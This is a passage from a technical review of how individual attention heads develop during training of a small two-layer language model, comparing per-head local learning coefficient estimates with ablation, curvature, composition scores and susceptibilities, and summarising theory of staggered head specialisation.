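Ablation has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation, since both measure how much the loss rises after a disturbance. An ablation makes a single change to a head's output, while the wrLLC averages over many small changes to the head's weights, but both leave the rest of the network as it is. Ji and colleagues note that removing a single head can miss a role that several heads share, for instance when a backup head takes over. It is useful to have both methods because they fail in different ways.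 In the two-layer model, one of the induction heads stood out more clearly in the wrLLC than under ablation, while ablation more clearly identified an early head that spent part of training attending to spaces.

### How far to trust the estimates

The two main caveats about whole-network estimates also apply to components. Checkpoints from the middle of training are unlikely to be at a minimum, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the values more than their size.

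Ji and colleagues avoid the first problem by changing the loss to the KL divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the perturbed network. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The measurement shows how easily changing a component's weights changes the network's predictions, but not whether the predictions get better or worse.

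The sampler also may not draw from the intended distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing guarantees rest on assumptions about the slope of the loss that probably fail for neural networks and do fail for deep linear networks. Step size adds to the difficulty, because with a step of 0.001 and the other settings of Wang and colleagues, the sampler overshoots in any direction where μ is above about 127, landing further from the trained value than it started. The largest μ they found for the whole network during training was about 5,000. A single head's μ can't exceed the whole network's at the same checkpoint and may be well below it, but some of the estimates could depend on the loss quite far from the checkpoint.

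Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known from theory. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts its step size to each weight, performed best. Wang and colleagues use plain SGLD.

The tether is harder to choose in larger models. Ji and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B, an open language model with 16 layers, the sampler under standard settings moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. When the tether was strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected little except the tether. They therefore sample one component at a time, measure displacements relative to the typical size of the weights, and restrict the draws to a region where the predictions stay the same.

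The size of an estimate therefore means little without the sampler settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), estimates for one trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's tether and step size changed. A fair comparison needs matching settings and components with similar numbers of weights. A whole layer will usually have a higher estimate than a head simply because it has far more weights.

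Even then, the order of two estimates can be wrong. Suppose head A has 10 directions with μ = 100, head B has 100 directions with μ = 0.5, and no other direction affects the loss. The true wrLLCs are 5 for A and 50 for B, but with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimates are 4.7 for A and 3.5 for B.

Wang and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the order of the heads' wrLLC estimates was very close to the order given by one type of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. It was also similar to the order of the heads' total curvatures. I think this is good evidence that the estimates rank heads by how much the loss depends on them. It is weaker evidence about the true wrLLC, because estimates dominated by shallow directions would follow total curvature anyway.

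## When each head develops in a two-layer language model

Wang and colleagues estimated the wrLLC of all 16 attention heads in the two-layer model over its 50,000 training steps. The heads have the same number of weights, so differences between their curves don't come from size. Each head's label gives its layer and position, both counted from zero, so 1:7 is the last of the eight heads in the second layer. One figure by Hoogland and colleagues counts from one and labels the same head 2:8. At the end of training, 0:1 and 0:4 were previous-token heads, 0:5 was the current-token head, 1:6 and 1:7 were induction heads, and the other eleven were multigram heads.

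### How the curves separate

The curves look similar early in training and then move apart, but those of heads with the same function tend to reach similar heights, have similar shapes and turn at similar steps. Wang and colleagues say they could not have confidently grouped the heads without seeing how the curves changed over training.

Another measurement of the same run also shows heads that start out alike. In their embryology study, Wang and colleagues described each token by 16 numbers, one for each head's response to it, and looked for the combination of heads along which tokens differed most. A single combination, in which all 16 heads respond in the same direction, accounted for 98.81 per cent of the variation between tokens at step 900 and 95.19 per cent at the end of training. The remaining share grew roughly fourfold, from about 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, but by this measure most of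 the variation was still common to all the heads.

The same study dates the separation roughly to steps 900 to 9,000, a period that covers LM2 and LM3. Until step 900, the heads' responses hardly depended on the kind of token, such as the start of a word, the end of a word or a number. Over the following steps, the average responses to the different kinds changed rapidly.

### Sorting heads by their curves

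To test whether curves reveal functions, Wang and colleagues labeled the heads without using the curves. For each head, they listed the 1,000 tokens that ablation harmed most. A program compared each listed token with four templates in this order: a repeated sequence, a pair that opens and closes, a common sequence with gaps, and a common sequence without gaps. The pairs include brackets, quotation marks, "neither … nor", and a question word followed by a question mark. The template that explained the most tokens determined the head's label.

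Some head labels are better supported than others. The template for opening and closing pairs explained 98 per cent of the tokens for head 1:5, 43.2 per cent for 1:3 and only 23.4 per cent for 0:7. When the researchers read the unexplained tokens for 0:7 themselves, they found many more bracket-like cases that the program had missed. The label "multigram head" covers every head that did not fit another type, including 1:5, which closes brackets, 1:0, which helps to predict prices and phrases such as "first-ever", and 1:4, which connects "prevent" to a later "from".

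Wang and colleagues then gave the curves to four clustering algorithms, which sort curves into groups without any information about the heads' functions:

- Euclidean K-means compares the heights of the curves step by step.
- K-means with dynamic time warping first stretches or compresses the time axis so that similar features line up.
- Shape-based K-means ignores differences in scale and compares only the shapes.
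- Hierarchical clustering starts with single heads and repeatedly merges the closest groups.

The input for each head was its curve on the training mix joined to its curve on computer code.

In layer 1 the algorithms agreed closely. With two groups, they separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four groups, the multigram heads split into twos. Heads 1:3 and 1:5, the only two in the layer that specialise in opening and closing pairs, were grouped together, as were 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4. The researchers found no obvious reason for this last division in the tokens the heads predict, although 1:1 and 1:2 both help start sentences after a double space. With enough groups, the two induction heads also separated from each other.

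In layer 0, the clusters match the head types only approximately, although Wang and colleagues say in their main text that the two coincide. With two groups, the algorithms put the multigram head 0:0 with the current-token head and both previous-token heads, and put the other four multigram heads in the second group. With three groups, some algorithms separated 0:5 from the rest of its group, while others separated 0:0. Head 0:7 was the next to split off.

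Each layer has only eight curves, which limits how much the clustering can prove. The researchers tried three standard scores for clustering quality and found that none worked well on so few curves, so they chose the number of groups by looking at the plots. They settled on three and four groups for layer 0, and two and four for layer 1. Layer 1 has 28 possible pairs of heads, so an algorithm that split off a pair at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of picking the two induction heads. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one. The agreement between algorithms adds little because they all worked on the same eight curves, and repeat training runs provide a better test.

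### Stored sequences and the final value

Among the multigram heads, a higher wrLLC at the end of training was associated with more memorised sequences. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct sequences that the templates found in each head's list of 1,000 tokens. Heads that specialise in brackets had the fewest, heads that mainly store sequences with gaps had slightly more, and heads that store contiguous sequences had the most. In layer 1, heads with a low wrLLC tended to be those whose behaviour fits one simple rule, such as closing a bracket or copying what followed an earlier token.

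This fits the interpretation of the wrLLC as a number of bits, because a head that applies one rule to thousands of different tokens needs less information than one that stores thousands of separate phrases.

But the counts are rough. The program recognised sequences with gaps only if they were on a list prepared in advance, which the researchers think left out quite a few. It counted contiguous sequences only if they occurred at least twice. Both rules lower the count most for heads that store many rare phrases. There are only eleven multigram heads, six of them in layer 1. The counts are good evidence that heads with a high wrLLC tend to store more sequences, but they can't show how much each additional sequence adds to the wrLLC.

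### Two induction heads at different times

In the whole-network account, the induction heads form in LM4, a stage of 8,500 steps. The separate curves show that the two heads formed at different times.

Heads 1:6 and 1:7 finished with almost the same wrLLC on the training mix, but 1:6 finished clearly higher on code. The code curve for 1:6 also reached both its inflection point (where the direction of bending changes) and its peak several thousand steps later than the curve for 1:7.

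Wang and colleagues checked this with the in-context learning score, which falls as the model benefits more from earlier text. They ablated 1:7 and recomputed the score over the course of training. Any remaining improvement must then come from other parts of the model, and 1:6 is the obvious candidate. The score now dropped at about the time the code curve of 1:6 peaked. When they ablated 1:6 instead, the score dropped at about the time the curve of 1:7 peaked.

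The researchers also measured both heads as one component, letting their weights vary together. On code, this joint curve peaked when the ordinary in-context learning score, with no head ablated, stopped falling. The peak therefore marks when the pair as a whole was finished, but it does not show that one head was ready several thousand steps before the other.

This is the best evidence in the study that components of the same type develop on their own schedules. Two very different measurements give the same order, one based on small changes to a head's weights and the other on removing its output. The two heads are also in the same layer, so ablating one leaves the other's input unchanged, which makes the test easier to interpret than it would be for heads in different layers.

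One weakness is that a multigram head could also contribute to the in-context learning score, since it can use words from much earlier in the text. The code curves may also be distorted, as can any estimate on text other than the training mix. The ablation test does not have this problem, but it gives a date only through its match with the curves. The comparison also comes from one training run, and only one of the three repeat runs produced two induction heads.

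The heads also differ slightly in function. Ablating 1:6 mostly harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while the examples for 1:7 were less tied to syntax. Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have strongly influenced 1:6. If so, 1:6 would have formed later partly because it learned something different, although the timing alone can't establish this.

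The date we give a head also depends on which part of its development we choose. In the embryology study, the heads' average response to induction patterns was small until about step 2,000, then grew slowly, and began to grow quickly some time before step 10,000. The slow growth started in LM2, about 6,500 steps before LM4 began. Dating induction heads by the first sign of change therefore puts them much earlier than dating them by a peak or by the end of the fall in the in-context learning score.

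### Heads that change role

Wang and colleagues repeated the ablation test at step 8,500, the end of LM3. The results show in more detail what some heads did before they took on their final roles.

Head 0:7 ended training as a bracket head. At step 8,500 it helped complete words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transformation", but none of these words were among its most affected tokens at the end of training. Earlier it had also helped complete "than" in comparisons that begin with "more", but by the end of training head 1:1 did this instead.

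Head 0:0 changed differently. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text. By the end of training this pattern had largely gone, and 0:0 was an ordinary multigram head with a preference for phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce". The researchers suspect that this early behaviour may explain why its wrLLC curve differs from those of the other multigram heads during the first three stages. This period overlaps with the one in which tokens made of spaces and line breaks formed a separate group in the embryology study. However, that study does not attribute the group to any single head, and suggests that the structure behind it may be spread over many heads.

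The prediction of some sequences also moved from layer 0 to layer 1. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", and head 1:0 did not appear to be involved. At the end of training, head 1:0 predicted "ago" in these phrases. Head 0:0 still predicted "ago" where it completes a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago", but not elsewhere.

These comparisons use two checkpoints 41,500 steps apart, so they don't show when a change took place. A head's list of the 1,000 most affected tokens can also change without the head losing an ability. If head 0:7 became much more important for brackets, words like "transient" could fall off its list even if it still helped a little with them.

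The researchers also estimated each head's LLC on the comparison with a one-layer model, which gives a better idea of the timing. In effect, the resulting curves track how much information a head holds about sequences that a one-layer model can predict. At first they resembled the ordinary wrLLC curves, but they began to separate at around LM3. During LM3, the curves of the multigram heads in layer 0 started to fall while those of the heads in layer 1 rose. In LM5 the layer 1 curves fell too, but much less.

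This fits the handover of "ago" from 0:0 to 1:0, and suggests such changes began around the same time in many heads. Wang and colleagues interpret these changes as part of a multigram circuit forming, in which the layer 0 heads increasingly supply information to the layer 1 heads.

A single head's curve is harder to interpret when the head changes roles. Head 0:7 ends up as a bracket head, but the tokens at step 8,500 show that it was mainly storing pieces of words when its wrLLC rose in LM2. Because a component's final label can be misleading, identifying a component-local stage requires evidence of what the component was doing at the time.

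Wang and colleagues describe the periods when a head's curve rises as rapid specialisation and the periods when it falls as refinement. They compare the falls to synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain removes connections between neurons, at different times in different regions. By analogy, we might expect different heads to develop on different schedules, but the evidence for this has to come from the model itself.

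### What repeats in other training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the same model three more times, with different random starting weights. The main types of head appeared in every run, but their positions and numbers varied.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| First repeat | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Second repeat | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
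| Third repeat | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The positions vary because the architecture is the same for every head in a layer. If we swapped two heads in the same layer before training, along with their weights, the network would compute the same function. Which head becomes an induction head therefore depends on small differences in the initial weights and on the order of the training text. To compare head 1:7's development across runs, we first have to find the heads that do the same job in the other runs.

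One way to do this is to use the shape of the curves. The researchers assigned the heads of the other runs to the groups that shape-based K-means had found in the original run. Most heads ended up with others of their type, but in layer 0 the method mistook a previous-token head for a current-token head in one run and failed to single out the current-token head in another. I think this is stronger evidence than the original clustering that a head's curve reflects its function, because the groups were fixed before the new curves were added. It comes from only three more runs of one small model on the same kind of data, though.

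LM3 does not appear in the whole-network curve of every run, so dating stages from that curve gives a boundary at the end of LM2 in only some runs. In all four runs, though, the wrLLC curves of the multigram heads started to fall after LM2. The whole-network curve doesn't have to fall when these heads' curves do, since other parts of the network may be changing in the opposite direction.

Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 in all five of their runs. They saw more variation late in training, where LM5 split into two further stages in three runs. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about LM3. The cause could be their different estimator settings, or they may have looked at different repeat runs. Settling the question would require applying both sets of settings to the same checkpoints.

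The embryology study also found both variation and regularity. Across four runs, different heads took on jobs such as induction, but the maps of tokens based on the heads' responses looked very similar and developed in similar ways. The researchers conclude that which head does which job is largely accidental, while the overall organisation depends to some degree on the architecture and the data.

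### Checking the dates against other measures

Wang and colleagues compared the wrLLC curves with two other measures of each head over training. The ablation score is the rise in loss when they replace the head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on a different text. The Hessian trace is the head's total curvature, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the head's weights.

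The researchers estimate total curvature without computing every second derivative. They multiply the matrix of second derivatives, H, by random vectors v whose entries are each +1 or −1, then average vᵀHv over those vectors. Each estimate uses 50 vectors and 100 text samples.

The measures agree on some heads and disagree on others, as the table shows.

| Head | wrLLC | Ablation scores | Total curvature |
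|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Similar to the other layer 0 multigram heads, but larger | Much higher than theirs, with a different shape, until LM5 | Peaks with the other layer 0 multigram heads |
| 0:5 | Clearly distinct | Rise from late LM2, peak in LM4, then fall | Distinct by its size |
| 1:6 | Clearly distinct from the multigram heads | Only a somewhat different shape | Could pass for a multigram head |
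| 1:7 | Clearly distinct from the multigram heads | Rise clearly in LM4 | Peaks later than the other heads |

The ablation scores support several of the dates. The scores for the two previous-token heads increased during LM4, when the induction heads that use their output formed. The type of ablation mattered little for most heads. The main exception was head 1:3, whose score had a small peak at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 when the researchers replaced its output with zero, but not when they used the other two methods. With zero ablation alone, they could have mistaken this peak for a local boundary.

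Ablation describes head 0:0 more accurately in the middle of training, but the wrLLC better predicts what the head became. The difference between the two measures is partly one of degree, since the clustering algorithms also separated 0:0 from most of the multigram heads.

The differences in total curvature are harder to interpret because the curves are noisy. Several heads have a long, uneven plateau where the wrLLC has a clear peak. Head 1:6 has a second peak, but the researchers can't tell whether it marks a real change, the end of a plateau or an error in the estimate. Head 1:7 peaks later than the others, whereas on code its wrLLC peaked before that of 1:6. These results concern different kinds of text, so they don't directly contradict each other. The curvature on code was too noisy to show which induction head formed first, and the evidence for their order comes from the wrLLC on code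 and the ablation test.

The wrLLC and total curvature are less independent than Wang and colleagues suggest, because shallow directions add to the wrLLC estimate roughly in proportion to their curvature. Wang and colleagues argue that the two measures are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, because the wrLLC uses the loss at many nearby points and total curvature uses second derivatives at a single point.

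The two measures should differ most in directions where the loss is already steep. If the second derivative in one direction doubles from 100 to 200, total curvature increases by 100, but the direction's contribution to the estimated wrLLC rises only from 0.47 to 0.48. This could explain why the whole network's curvature kept increasing after LM4, when its LLC had almost stopped rising. Directions that already mattered may have become steeper, while few new ones appeared.

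The researchers also tried two related measures on the whole network. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights, gave much the same curve as total curvature but with more noise. The approximate rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions in which the curvature exceeds a threshold, depended heavily on the threshold and did not show the known stage boundaries, so they considered it inconclusive.

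The curvature of separate heads locates the boundary between LM2 and LM3 no more precisely than whole-network curvature does. The layer 0 multigram heads share a curvature peak that the researchers place around the end of either LM2 or LM3, two points 2,000 steps apart. Curvature is therefore evidence of a turning point in these heads at roughly the time their wrLLC curves begin to fall, but it can't confirm that the turning point came at the start of LM3.

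## Heads that develop together as circuits

An induction head needs information that a previous-token head has already written. When one head depends on another like this, it may make more sense to date when the group forms than when each head does. This view lies between a single schedule for the whole network and a separate schedule for every head. Testing it requires measuring which heads work together and when in training they start to do so.

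### How much one head reads from another

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more attention its position receives, and the head then copies in the values, weighted by attention. A later head can therefore use an earlier head's output in three ways: through its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named these Q-, K- and V-composition. Wang and colleagues compute the strength of each as

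score = ‖M W‖ / ( ‖M‖ · ‖W‖ )

W is the matrix that turns what the earlier head attends to into what that head writes. M belongs to the later head, and for K-composition it is the matrix that matches queries with keys. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If the earlier head writes along a single direction in the residual stream and the later head's keys read from a single direction, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Real heads use many directions, which lowers the score. In a residual stream with 256 entries, two unrelated random matrices score about 0.06, and two heads that spread their writing and reading evenly over the same 32 directions score only about 0.18. Whether a pair's score rises or falls during training is therefore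 more informative than its level.

The score depends only on the weights, not on any text, so it can't show whether the later head attends to the positions where the information is, or whether the information improves any prediction. A head that writes very weakly can score as high as one that writes strongly, because the formula divides by the size of W. A rising score is a reason to suspect a circuit, but confirming that there is one takes an experiment on the running model.

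### The induction circuit

In the "Dursley" example, the previous-token head at the first "ley" attends to "urs" and writes to the residual stream that "urs" came just before. The induction head's key at that position then includes this information. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches keys that mark "urs" as the previous token, so it attends to the first "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. This is K-composition, because the previous-token head's output enters the induction head through its keys.

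In the two-layer language model, the parts of this circuit developed at different times. K-composition between the previous-token heads and the induction heads rose gradually from about step 2,000, early in LM2, and more steeply from about step 8,500, when LM4 starts. Attention to the previous token grew mainly during LM3 and LM4, and the induction heads' attention pattern developed last, mostly in LM4.

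The heads began to compose thousands of steps before induction was visible, and they may have been composing for another purpose. Wang and colleagues found that at step 8,500 the future previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and the future induction heads were still helping to predict simple sequences. A layer 1 head could have read from 0:1 because 0:1 was useful for phrases. The early rise in the score therefore shows when the heads became connected, but not that the connection already served induction.

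There is some evidence that the earlier heads also changed with their partners. The total curvature of heads 0:1 and 0:4 plateaued in mid-training until their composition scores with the induction heads reached a maximum. The curves are noisy, but if the link is real, a boundary in a layer 0 head's curve marks a change in the interaction between two layers.

### The multigram circuit

The induction circuit was known before anyone estimated an LLC for it, but Wang and colleagues also used the curves to look for a circuit that nobody had described. They started from the observation that the two-layer model behaves for a while like a one-layer model, until around LM3. One-layer models can store pairs of tokens and simple phrases with gaps, but some longer patterns may require heads in different layers to cooperate. If the model learned such cooperation, it should have begun to do so around LM3.

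The comparison with a one-layer model gave similar evidence, since the curves for the layer 0 multigram heads began to fall during LM3. Wang and colleagues concluded that the multigram heads in the two layers stored sequences separately until about the end of LM3, and that the layer 1 heads then learned harder patterns with support from layer 0.

The composition scores fit this account. K-composition between the multigram heads in the two layers fell during LM2 and began to rise again in LM4. This happened for all five layer 0 multigram heads, and each one's scores with the six layer 1 multigram heads rose almost in parallel. During the same stage, composition between the multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall, as though the network's connections were separating into two groups.

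The parallel rise does not show that thirty pairs of heads are coordinating at once, because the scores are not independent. All six scores for each layer 0 head contain the same matrix W. If that head starts writing in directions that the layer 1 heads already read, all six scores rise even though only one head has changed. Even so, five separate layer 0 heads did turn around in the same stage.

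To find out whether the connections mattered for predictions, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which alters what one head receives and leaves the rest of the network alone. They tested head 1:5, which closes brackets, on artificial sentences with parentheses:

1. They ran the model with the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and saved what 1:5 produced under these conditions.
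2. They ran the model again with nothing replaced, except that they inserted the saved output of 1:5.
3. They compared the loss with that of the untouched model. Any increase comes from the layer 0 heads' influence on 1:5, because every other part of the network received its normal input.

On nested parentheses, as in "(see Smith (2010) for details)", the loss began to increase around the time the layer 0 heads appeared, from the composition scores, to be changing role. On unnested parentheses, the same replacement made predictions worse during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. Removing 1:5 itself sharply increased the loss in both cases.

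The difference probably arises because, in simple text, head 1:5 can look for an opening bracket and predict the matching closing bracket. In the nested example, the nearest opening bracket before "for details" is already closed, so the head has to find the outer one instead. This is easier if an earlier layer has marked which brackets are still open, but the researchers did not establish that the layer 0 heads provide this information. As far as they know, nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on ordinary text.

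The sentences without nesting control for the unusual input that head 1:5 receives when five heads are replaced with their averages. That input might increase the loss even if 1:5 did not use those heads for brackets, but it did little harm to simple brackets at the end of training, so it can't fully explain the harm to nested ones. The experiment does not show which of the five heads 1:5 needs. It also covers only one layer 1 head in one training run, so the evidence for a circuit involving all eleven multigram heads comes mostly from the composition scores.

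The current-token head, 0:5, doesn't clearly belong to either circuit. Its composition with the layer 1 multigram heads rose sharply towards the end of LM4 and fell just as sharply early in LM5. Wang and colleagues don't fully understand its role. They would have missed the connection if they had checked the composition scores only at the end of training.

### Grouping heads by their response to new text

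Composition scores compare heads in different layers two at a time. Another approach is to change the data slightly and see which heads respond alike. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

Mixing a small share h of another kind of text, such as computer code, into the training data makes some weight settings near the checkpoint fit the data better and others worse, which changes how often the sampler would visit them. The wrLLC estimate is based on the average rise in the original loss when only one head's weights vary. The head's susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. It is therefore closely related to how fast the head's refined LLC changes with the data, but not identical, because the refined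 LLC would use the loss on the new mixture.

Measuring this doesn't require retraining the model. The rate equals minus the covariance between the rise in the original loss and the extra loss on the new text, taken over random changes to the weights. Baker and colleagues can therefore also calculate a susceptibility for a single token in its context.

For example, suppose that two changes to a head's weights are equally likely. One leaves every loss unchanged. The other raises the overall loss by 0.02 and the loss on a particular token by 0.5, which is 0.48 more than the overall increase. The covariance between the overall loss and this extra loss is 0.0024, so the susceptibility is −0.0024. Damaging the head makes the token less likely, so Baker and colleagues would say that the head *expresses* the token. If the second change had instead lowered the token's loss by 0.5, the susceptibility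 would be +0.0026. Damaging the head would then make the token more likely, and they would say that the head *suppresses* it.

They calculated these values for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents, court opinions and emails. In each layer, they then looked for the combinations of heads along which the tokens differed most. As in the embryology study, the strongest combination was the one that all heads shared, which accounted for 95.34 per cent of the variation in layer 0 and 99.14 per cent in layer 1.

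The second combination separated the heads by circuit. In layer 0, it separated the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and the current-token head 0:5 from the multigram heads. In layer 1, it separated the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 from the six multigram heads. The heads of the induction circuit tended to express repeated patterns, while the others tended to suppress them. Baker and colleagues found the same division in all four training runs, even though the heads with these roles are in different positions in each run. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so four matching results are very unlikely to be chance.

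However, this second combination accounted for only 1.83 per cent of the variation in layer 0 and 0.39 per cent in layer 1. Because the researchers analysed the layers separately, the calculation could not by itself link heads 0:1 and 1:6. They linked the two because both respond to repeated patterns and earlier work had already identified the circuit. When Wang and colleagues analysed all 16 heads together in the embryology study, the second combination mostly separated layer 0 from layer 1. Within each layer, the induction circuit's heads were still at the same end of the scale in all four runs.

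A third combination included the bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, along with 1:4, which mainly predicts set phrases. Baker and colleagues consider this match less clear than the one for induction. The combination groups 0:7 with 1:5, as expected from the multigram circuit, but it explains even less of the variation.

The grouping also depends on the text used to produce it. Shifting the data towards general web pages hardly separated the heads. Such pages already make up about 18 per cent of the Pile, the collection of text from which the training data came. Only text that contains more of the patterns the heads treat differently can separate them.

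It is also uncertain how literally to take "suppression". For the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility was almost unrelated to the change in its loss when they ablated the head, and to the head's direct effect on the token's score. They take the mismatch with ablation as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information. That is possible, but neither test confirms that a head with positive susceptibility works against a token. The evidence for the grouping of heads is stronger than the evidence for what each group does.

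### When the groups appear

Those results describe the model at the end of training. Baker and colleagues also pooled susceptibilities from 29 checkpoints of the original run, for whole datasets instead of single tokens. The first combination, the shared response of all heads, now accounted for 85.78 per cent of the variation. The second, with 10.76 per cent, contrasted head 0:1 with the six layer 1 multigram heads. The third contrasted 0:0 and 0:5 with 0:2, 0:7 and the two induction heads.

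This supports treating the layer 1 multigram heads as a group throughout training. The evidence for the induction circuit is weaker, because head 0:5 and the induction heads are now on opposite sides of the third combination. This type of analysis also gives one grouping for the entire run and does not show when that grouping formed.

The embryology study comes closer to dating the change. On its map of tokens, repeated patterns were still mixed with other tokens at step 9,000 and clearly separate at step 17,500. Over the same interval, the share of variation among these tokens explained by the second combination of heads rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The study mapped only four checkpoints, so the separation could have happened at any point in those 8,500 steps. Still, this agrees with the attention patterns, where most of the change occurs in LM4.

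In all four runs, the responses to repeated patterns in layer 1 followed very similar curves. Other parts of the maps developed differently but ended up similar. For example, tokens made of spaces and line breaks split off from the main body partway through training in only two of the runs. Similar groups of heads at the end of training therefore may not have formed through the same intermediate stages.

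### Two heads that divide one task

Heads can also depend on each other without exchanging information. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with a single attention layer to sort lists of numbers. As the LLC fell, two heads divided the vocabulary so that each handled its own range of numbers. The researchers regard this as simpler than having the heads cover overlapping ranges.

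Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so this pair has no composition score. The two heads influence each other's training through the loss. Once one head handles the small numbers well, the loss would fall only a little if the second head handled them too, and training can push it towards the large ones. A researcher who looked only for composition would miss this kind of group.

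The LLC changed in different directions too, falling while the sorting heads divided their task but rising through most of LM4 while the induction circuit formed. The whole-network curve therefore doesn't change in one consistent way when heads coordinate. Heads also divide labour outside artificial tasks, since the language model's two induction heads, like the sorting heads, are in the same layer and one is more specialised in code.

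### Does a head have a schedule of its own?

When a head develops can depend on when its partner does. As a small example, let v and u again stand for how strongly an earlier head writes some information and a later head reads it, and let the loss now be (1 − uv)². Training pushes u upwards with a force of 2v(1 − uv). If v is zero, u doesn't move. If both are 0.01, the force is about 0.02. But if the earlier head has already developed, so that v = 1 while u is still 0.01, the force is about 1.98, roughly a hundred times stronger. The later head would then develop quickly, and its wrLLC curve would show a sharp local stage whose timing depended on v.

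The two heads need not depend on each other equally. If we add a term (1 − v)² to represent another use for the earlier head's output, v starts growing at once, and u follows when v is large enough. This may have been the case for the previous-token heads, because they helped to predict ordinary phrases before the induction heads used their output. They could then have developed partly independently, while the induction heads could form only after them.

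In each of the four training runs, the number of previous-token heads matched the number of induction heads, which is a little more evidence of dependence. If each number were equally likely to be one or two, independently of the other, they would match in all four runs one time in sixteen, so four runs are too few to rule out coincidence.

Whether a head has its own schedule therefore depends on which change we are dating. A previous-token head in layer 0 receives no input from other heads, so we can date its attention pattern without referring to them. A layer 1 head's attention pattern, however, depends on what layer 0 has written, and a composition score is defined for a pair of heads. To date when induction starts to improve predictions, we have to treat the circuit as the unit.

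But a schedule for each circuit would still have to allow for heads that join at different times and heads that belong to more than one group. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 formed several thousand steps apart, even though both could read from the same two previous-token heads. Head 0:5 responded to text the way the induction circuit did, but for a time it also composed strongly with the multigram heads.

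## How separate transitions add up to a whole-network curve

Heads in the same layer have the same architecture and train on the same text, yet some develop thousands of steps after others. In a few simplified models, researchers can calculate when each head will change. The calculations show what delays one head relative to another, and when many heads should change together and visibly change a whole-network curve.

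### Why heads start at different times

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) train one attention layer to find the single informative token in a sequence. Every token is random noise, but the informative one also contains a signal, a mixture of a few fixed directions in proportions that change from one sequence to the next. Each head is one vector. It scores every token by how well the token matches that vector, turns the scores into attention weights, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The model averages the outputs of its heads and has to reproduce the informative token.

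If the number of entries in each token, D, is very large, a few equations describe the whole training run. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. All the heads first move together towards the average signal, in a time that does not depend on D. They begin to move apart and specialise only after a time proportional to log D. In one example with two heads and D = 10,000, the signal had a constant part and a part whose sign flipped at random. The heads began to pick up the constant part at about time 1 and to specialise in the flipping part at about time 10.

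The heads change slowly at first because they start close to a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. At the start of training, a head overlaps with the flipping direction by a random amount of about 1/√D, or 0.01 in this example. Training pushes the head in that direction in proportion to the existing overlap, so the overlap grows exponentially and takes time proportional to log D to reach about 1.

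A much simpler equation shows what this does to the shape of a head's curve. Let a be how far a head has developed, from 0 to 1, and let it grow at the rate

da/dt = s · a · (1 − a)

where s is the strength of the signal that the head learns from. The result is an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends studying simple layered models first, describes a model by Nam and colleagues in which each skill develops in the same S-shaped way.

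A head that starts at a = 0.01 is half developed at time 4.6/s and takes 4.4/s to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Halving s doubles both times, so on a logarithmic time axis the transition looks the same but is further to the right. A smaller starting value delays the transition without lengthening it. From a = 0.0001, the midpoint is at 9.2/s and the transition still takes 4.4/s.

Differences in signal strength thus give the transitions an order. In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, the heads first learn the direction along which the signal varies most, then weaker ones, passing near one saddle point after another. Zhang, Singh and colleagues, in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found the same saddle-to-saddle pattern in a model that does regression from examples in its input. Their model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns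 a head's scores into proportions. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that the heads of a linear-attention model become active one at a time. Each learns the strongest feature that no head has learned yet, while the other heads hardly change. The loss drops whenever a head becomes active and levels off in between.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the theory to several kinds of network. Gradient descent first finds solutions that need few units, then solutions that need more. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

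### When heads start together

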